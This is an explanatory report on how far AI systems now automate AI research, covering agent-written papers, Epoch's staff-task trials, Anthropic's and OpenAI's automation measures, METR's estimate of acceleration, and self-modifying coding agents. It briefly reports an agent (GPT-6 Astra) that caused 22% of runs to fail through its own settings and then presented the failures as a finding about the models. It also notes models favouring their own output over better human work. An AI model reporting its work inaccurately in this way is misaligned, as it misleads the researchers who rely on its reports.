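The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. They later graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for graphics processors, and full access to the web.

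The AI systems handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the harness. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They started with sensible ideas, which the human authors said were similar to their own early approaches. Even so, the persona paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgment about what is publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to forget instructions. The agent on the persona project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of the project arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the argument "a kind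 of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

To test whether the harness had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, the harness that OpenAI makes for its own models. If the agent stopped early, another model reviewed the paper and an outer loop sent the agent back to work. The new agent found real data with a natural shift, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small and contributed nothing new. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on trying out hypotheses before it tested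 one at scale.

This makes it less likely that a faulty harness caused the failures, but the team repeated only one question once, so a much better harness might still help. Earlier, after some trial runs, the team had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original harness. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to fix the underlying problems.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could have lowered a borderline paper's score by a point or two, but they are a less plausible explanation for a 1 and a 2, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers. A bigger limitation is that no person attempted either question in six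 days. The human authors had taken months, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a top conference's standard, but not how a person would have done with the same deadline.

### Everyday work at a research institute

Much research work is smaller than a conference paper. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. The idea began with Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one researcher tried to hand a few regular tasks to AI agents. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

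In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give each task a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and score the model by the percentage its work meets. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

In November, Epoch graded six newer models by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and Astra, the two leaders, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the 17-point gap reflects something that the index largely does not measure.

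A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and somebody still has to find and fix the rest. In October Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted that report would have been misled about the models, even if the code and charts were perfect.

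No task reached staff standard partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for models. The scores are a better measure of progress. Fable 5.1 got 65% in October, so the Fable models gained 17 points in about a month if the two rounds are comparable.

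Hong also found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans. In the "select" step of the research pipeline, a team that asked a model to choose between the model's analysis and a colleague's could therefore publish the worse one.

The open-ended study does not contradict this, even though its AI reviewers kept rejecting papers by AI agents. Those reviewers never had to choose between an agent's paper and a better human one, and both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

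### Why the results differ

| Study | What people fixed in advance | Who judged | Length of the work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Problem, data and metric | A scoring script | Up to 120 hours | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| Next-step test | Everything up to one decision | A Claude that knew the ending | One suggestion | The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time |
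| Open-ended study | The research question | Authors of the original papers | Six days | Reject and strong reject |
| Epoch's trial | The task | Epoch, by hand | One work task | At best 82%, with no task at staff standard |

The use of newer models explains only part of the difference between the best and worst results. Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected papers, also scored 0.84 as a Researcher on TasteVal, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best experts. Its reasoning settings differed between the two studies, but a model can clearly design experiments about as well as an expert on one kind of problem and fail badly on another.

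The most direct evidence about specification comes from a variation on TasteVal. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and did not tell the models how their work would be scored, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as success. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, a drop of more than half for each. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the comparison with experts is unfair to the models because the experts worked on the easier version.

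The scoring method matters because a script, like the tests in Nguyen's project, checks only the numbers, while the graders in the open-ended study judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion. A script also gives simple feedback, usually within ten minutes in TasteVal. The AI reviews in the open-ended study often listed ten or more weaknesses and mixed fatal ones with trivial ones, so the agents had to decide which to act on.

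The number of decisions an agent makes between corrections probably matters more than the length of the project, since a TasteVal run can last almost as long as the open-ended projects did. If an agent makes a sound decision 95% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it has a 36% chance of making 20 decisions without a bad one. A clear score after every experiment lets it recover from a bad choice. The detector agent had no such score, and after 14 hours it never returned to the approaches it had given up.

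As in the leaf-disease example, part of the credit for a good result in TasteVal belongs to the people who chose the metric and built data that made improvement easy to see.

### Choosing the question

People supplied the problem in all four studies, as they did when Anthropic's agents investigated whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers have done much less to test whether a model can choose a good problem.

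Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those the scientist had published, but mostly failed to propose better questions. This is the same split between designing a study and choosing what to study, in a field where study design usually has no score to improve.

The choice of experiments is also harder to grade. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers decided which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. A model is scored on how often it agrees with these decisions, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

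## How much of AI development is done by AI, and how much progress is due to it?

Models can now carry out much of a research project once people have chosen the question and how to score the results, and AI companies use them this way every day. Reports about this often confuse the share of the work that AI performs with the share of progress that would not have happened without AI.

An AI's share of the work can be very different from its share of the progress, as in the leaf-disease project. The agent wrote and ran all 60 training recipes, so it did nearly all the labour at those two steps. Suppose Ben's basic script would have scored 88% on the held-out test, and that without an agent he would have tried ten recipes by hand and reached 90.5%. The project reached 90.9%, a gain of 2.9 points, and the agent caused 0.4 of them, or about 14%. An agent could also cause most of the gain while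 doing little of the work, for example by spending five minutes suggesting one very good idea.

### A task list and a scale from 0 to 5

Measuring AI's share of the work in AI development requires a list of the tasks involved. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version, with more than sixty tasks that go into building models at a leading AI company. It is named after O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations that economists use to track automation. O\*NET's closest entry, for computer research scientists, is too vague to help, because almost anything they do could count as solving problems with hardware and software.

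Epoch AI groups the tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. These cover roughly the same ground as the seven steps from question to paper, plus work that a university project rarely includes, such as keeping large computing clusters healthy and serving models to the public. Epoch AI splits a task in two if AI would plausibly take over the parts at very different times. It then rates each task from 0 to 5:

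- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally handy for looking something up or polishing text.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of it and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
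- 5, autonomous: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Rating tasks separately is more informative than giving a whole project a single grade. But Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective, and a list of the tasks people do today may become outdated. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems may pass on results in other ways, so memo writing could disappear without anyone automating it.

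### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own staff's work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measurement is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

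By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions and assembles the result. At level 4, a person supervises and approves the work. None of the work was fully autonomous, so people may have taken part in all of it, including the 26% that Claude led.

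The measured share of work done by AI also depends on how much weight each category of work gets. Suppose that 26 of every 100 logged tasks are small bug fixes led by Claude, each of which would take a person 20 minutes, and that the other 74 would take a day each. Claude leads 26% of the tasks, but they make up only about 1.4% of the working time. If categories are weighted by how often they appear in the sample, common chores will dominate the index. Weighting by hours would be better, but would still give little weight to a one-hour meeting that decides what the company trains for the next three months. Work that leaves few written records, such as thinking or talking in a corridor, may not enter the sample at all, and people probably do much of it.

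Using Claude to investigate and rate Claude's work could distort the result. Epoch AI found in its trials that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work. Some of the records may be summaries that Claude agents wrote about their own sessions, and a rater relying on them could mistake something like the 0.27 factor in Nguyen's project for a success. If the investigator and the rater share a blind spot, using two models instead of one will not reveal it.

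The effect could be large because so much work sits just below the threshold. If the rater wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks that belong at level 3, about seven of the 26 points would be errors. The February figure is some evidence against such a bias, because a rater with the same bias should have found more than 1% then. This assumes that level 3 was already common and that the rater did not change between the two dates. Human ratings of a random sample, reported with the rate of agreement, would show how serious the problem is.

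The growth from under 1% to 26% probably reflects a real change, but its size depends on where the threshold lies. A task that moves from just under level 4 to just over it adds its full weight to the index. If many kinds of work crossed that line within a few months, the index could rise quickly even though each task changed only a little.

### Three agent-workdays for every human one

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

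An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, often with many agents running at once. The count includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. It doesn't measure how much a person would have achieved in that time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds one agent-workday, and ten agents that duplicate one another's work for eight hours add ten.

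Use is also uneven. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. The 3.1 figure is a total for the whole organisation, so heavy users could account for most of it.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. This measure understates planning because OpenAI counted tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A decision to cancel a program can be written in a few words, while the program itself may run to thousands of lines.

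However, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in decision-making across about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The users worked in many occupations, so the sessions are only indirect evidence about AI research.

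OpenAI's figures on how often people intervened are more informative than its runtime figure. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been trivial and others as decisive as Nguyen's redesign, but OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between them.

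### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At Google, AI wrote 50% of new code, according to company data cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic also says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere on the same page it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, though output had already begun to climb in 2025. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

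Even if every line were as good as before, research would not go eight times faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each week coding and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. If coding becomes eight times faster and the rest stays the same, the old week's work takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.5625 weeks,

so the researcher works 1 ÷ 0.5625 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the work would remain.

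### From code to research output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, starts from the same two numbers, eight and one half, but concludes that AI has probably more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. The results differ because the calculation above applies the eightfold increase to coding speed, whereas Anthropic observed it in the amount of code written. If coding were eight times faster and each project needed as much code as before, a researcher would complete 1.8 times as many projects and so write only 1.8 times as much code. With coding as half the work, total code could not more than double under this assumption, however fast coding became.

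Anthropic's staff must therefore be using more code for each unit of other work. If they spend their time sensibly, the extra code has some value, though less per line than before. Kwa uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to estimate how much:

researcher uplift = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output grew, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, about 2.8. Eightfold growth is three doublings, and each doubling of code multiplies the value of research by 1.41.

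That formula fixes how easily code can replace other work, which nobody has measured. Kwa therefore tries a more general version with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, a number that is low if a researcher needs code and thinking together, like left and right shoes, and high if one can stand in for the other. The observed eightfold increase constrains the result:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed to give 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
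|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less of their time coding, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce that much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, but this is a coincidence that holds only when output has grown about eightfold.

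The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa set β at 50% because that was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. With β at one third, the same formula gives exactly 2, and at one quarter it gives 1.7. A company where coding took only a quarter of researchers' time before AI would therefore fall below Kwa's threshold, even if the rest of the argument is correct.

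Kwa also objects that AI may speed up routine code more than important code, which would reduce the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83, in the middle of that range, reduces output per person from 8 to 4.4 times the baseline and uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the growth, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and output still rose to 8 times the baseline by the second quarter of 2026.

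People may also write code because it has become easy or fun. Kwa's examples from METR include rebuilding a project's entire statistical method to make one quick check. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the formula estimates the value of code from how much time people are willing to spend on it. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so their choices were probably a poor guide to value. Kwa points out that, unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers had little experience with AI.

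Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, but notes that others at METR disagree. This figure seems defensible but rather precise, given how much it depends on an informal estimate of β. Any help with tasks other than coding would raise the uplift.

Researcher uplift also differs from the overall speed of research and development, which depends on computing power too. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which overall speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.8 times makes overall speed about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling overall speed takes an uplift of 3.5 times. This is how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace while its researchers produced more than twice as much.

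### What staff say about their own uplift

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a survey like this mostly captures "vibes" and does not clearly correspond to any definition of uplift. Respondents have to imagine several months of work without tools they now use constantly. Some will imagine typing the same code by hand, while others will remember that they would have written a shorter program or skipped it.

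Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value if, for example, people use the time they save to make charts that nobody needed. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

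### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures all measure inputs: tasks, hours, code and effort. A company's progress shows up in its models, so METR also tried to determine whether the models were improving faster, and why.

Attribution is fairly easy when people log each improvement separately. In a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, every new record has a measured speed-up and a list of contributors. METR (2026) found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that credited an AI agent alongside a person, and judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. No such list exists for a frontier model, because hundreds of people, many agents and a growing supply of computing power all contribute to it. METR (2026) noted in July that attributing progress to AI requires separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed,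 and that the measure lags because gains become visible only once a model has them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the most thorough attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

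The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

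That judgment covers well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a broader claim. Results may differ on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time with OpenAI's and Google's data on real research tasks. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's. The pace of development could still have doubled, since ability on real tasks could start far lower and still grow faster than before. But the gap makes a benchmark index a doubtful measure of all of a model's abilities.

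The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier results were understated, part of the speed-up came from a baseline that was too low.

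Unreleased models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the points quite well. Training one unusually large model might explain a single jump, but not a lasting change in the growth rate, which needs a lasting cause.

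Outsiders cannot settle much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on them. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR's judgment deserves more weight than a company's own claim because METR had no obvious stake in a high number, but readers cannot retrace how METR reached it.

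### What "80% due to AI" means

METR's tentative estimate is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This is easy to misread as 80% of Anthropic's progress. Call the old pace 1 and the current pace 2. The acceleration is the extra 1, and 80% of that is 0.8. Without the additional AI help, Anthropic would therefore still have progressed at a pace of 1.2, and that help caused 0.8 ÷ 2 = 40% of its current progress. The same arithmetic gives quite different answers for other paces that METR considered possible:

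| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without the additional AI help | Share of current progress due to that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% |

The table holds the 80% fixed, although METR calls it substantially uncertain too. The shares also leave out whatever AI was contributing between March 2024 and October 2025, when people already had some AI assistance.

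The 80% figure depends on a counterfactual estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed if its staff had lacked this help and everything else had been the same. Nobody can observe that scenario, and people can describe it in different ways. If Anthropic switched off its agents tomorrow, work would slow sharply, because engineers would have to take over a large body of code they had not written. If it had never had them, it would probably have hired more engineers and chosen projects that needed less code. AI looks more important when the comparison is with the first scenario than with the second.

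The causes of faster progress also multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI help and a new training method each raise the pace by a factor of 1.41, so that together they double it. Removing either one lowers the pace from 2 to 1.41, which eliminates 59% of the acceleration. The two shares add up to 118%, so any split that adds up to 100% requires a choice about how to divide the gain they produce together. Co-authors face the same problem in dividing credit when neither could have written the paper alone.

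Lorica writes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR judged that AI played a smaller role in starting the acceleration in late 2025 than in sustaining it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

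A possible reason, according to Cotra, is that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining a faster pace takes more and more research labour. Anthropic's human workforce has grown at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide the rest.

The same reasoning implies that AI has sped up researchers' work by a very large factor. For overall progress to have doubled in speed when compute has not sped up, the methods for using compute must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Those improvements need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra also allows for the easy ideas already being used up, and estimates a speedup of very roughly ten times today, close to the twelvefold uplift that some Anthropic staff informally report.

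This agreement is weaker than it looks. Staff reports like these have overstated uplift before, and Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.5. Anthropic has stronger internal models now, so uplift has probably grown, but a fourfold rise in a few months would be remarkable. If the true uplift this autumn was nearer four, then either Cotra's model overstates how much labour a given acceleration requires, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The result also depends heavily on the model used. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, an uplift of only 3.5 is enough to double the pace.

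A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's page of short posts, suggests a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

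Epoch AI dates the earlier change across the industry to about April 2024 and also connects it with reasoning models. The timing might help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up during the comparison period.

METR's view and the blogger's are partly compatible, because new training methods could have started Anthropic's acceleration and AI help could have sustained it. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond the initial change, apparently without much help from agents. A sustained acceleration is therefore weaker evidence for AI's role than Cotra suggests. The public evidence supports a real speed-up and some contribution from AI. Judging whether AI contributed nearer 80% or 40% of the acceleration depends mostly on material that Anthropic has withheld.

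According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI rather than more computing power. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, but the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

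### Measurements that could narrow the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and recommend using several together, because none is perfect. Some, such as staff surveys and tests of models on research tasks, are already common. Others would address the gaps in the arguments above.

One useful measure is how researchers divide their time. If Anthropic published the share of time its staff spent on coding before and after they had agents, Kwa would no longer have to guess β, and the share after would show which row of the elasticity table is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues consider this data somewhat harder to collect than headcount, and suggest that outside groups build time-tracking software for it.

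Another measure is the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to things like computing rather than salaries. If agents are replacing human labour, this share should rise. It would also rise if a company trained larger models, so interpreting it requires data on how the company divides its computing power between training, experiments and running agents. Companies could give these figures to auditors or governments in confidence, or publish totals for the whole industry, which would address some of Anthropic's concern about helping competitors.

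Chan and colleagues also recommend randomised trials comparing people working with and without AI. These measure the counterfactual directly, at least for single tasks. But Kwa reports that METR could not run a new trial to measure current uplift because developers were too unwilling to work without AI. A company could instead give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Nobody would have to give up tools they already had, but the comparison would measure only what the newest model added. Teams that share code would also pass some of the benefit to one another.

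## When a model is said to improve itself, what did people decide?

If AI causes a large share of a company's progress, people may say that its models are improving themselves. Self-improvement here means that an AI system changes itself, its harness or its successor to improve performance. People use the word for changes to four different things.

The agent in the leaf-disease example could in principle have changed any of them. If it rewrote its own instructions and tools to recover from crashes more easily, it would change its harness. If it found a faster version of Ben's training script, it would change a program outside itself. If it trained a model, whether the leaf classifier or the base model inside the agent, it would change weights, the numbers a model learns during training. And if it decided to study soil instead of leaves, it would change the research agenda.

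An agent that can make one of these changes may be unable to make the others, and a better leaf classifier doesn't make the agent better at research. A reader judging a claim of self-improvement therefore needs to know what changed, what stayed fixed, who set the goal and who scored the result.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove such things about a practical coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then has five steps:

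1. The software picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well.
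5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in about two weeks. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also started to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

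The base model never changed, so all of the gain came from the harness. The gain also carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the code and a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, attempted the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents got better at improving agents or whether 80 rounds of changes simply added up. They ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. That version made progress early on and then levelled off, which is good evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

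In another comparison, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version. It did worse than the full system, because one bad change made all later progress harder. The archive therefore mattered too, and people had designed it. The agents could not edit it or the rule for picking parents.

Other systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works. But letting an agent edit more code doesn't change who picks the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, since modifying an agent is itself a coding task. That is reasonable for a coding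 agent, but the argument wouldn't work for one that designs drugs.

### A faster training program

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

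In this test, a program changes while Claude's weights and the correctness checks stay fixed. Anthropic sets the goal, and the score comes from a timer. The program trains a small test model, so making it faster does not improve Claude. The rise from 3 to 52 compares different Claude models. It shows that successive models got much better at the task, not that any of them improved itself by doing it.

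Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up in real training. A multiple can also give the wrong impression of the time saved. Suppose the original code takes 52 minutes, the person's version takes 13 and Mythos Preview's takes one. The two versions save 39 and 51 minutes, a difference that matters little to a researcher who runs the code once, but one who runs thousands of small experiments could run 13 times as many in the same period with Mythos Preview's version.

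OpenAI has a similar test based on NanoGPT, scored by the share of training time that the agent eliminates. The best human solution scores 72.38%, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a substantial improvement over the company's previous model but cautions that the test does not show an ability to design and operate training runs at the largest scale.

A program found in this way could still help to build the next model. The commentary *AI Trains AI* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, which can optimise low-level code used in training, although Gemini, the model that proposes the changes, does not learn during the search. If a later model benefits from the code, it is because engineers decided to use it.

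### Weak models teaching strong ones

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. To study this problem on a small scale, researchers have a weak model teach a stronger one and measure how much the student learns despite its teacher's mistakes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project Anthropic published in April 2026.

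In the main task, the teacher labels pairs of chatbot replies by which one people would prefer, and the student trains on those labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the student would score if it trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the pairs right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

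Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents recovered 97%, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. In the invented example, the researchers' result would correspond to 64.6% of pairs right and the agents' to 79.4%.

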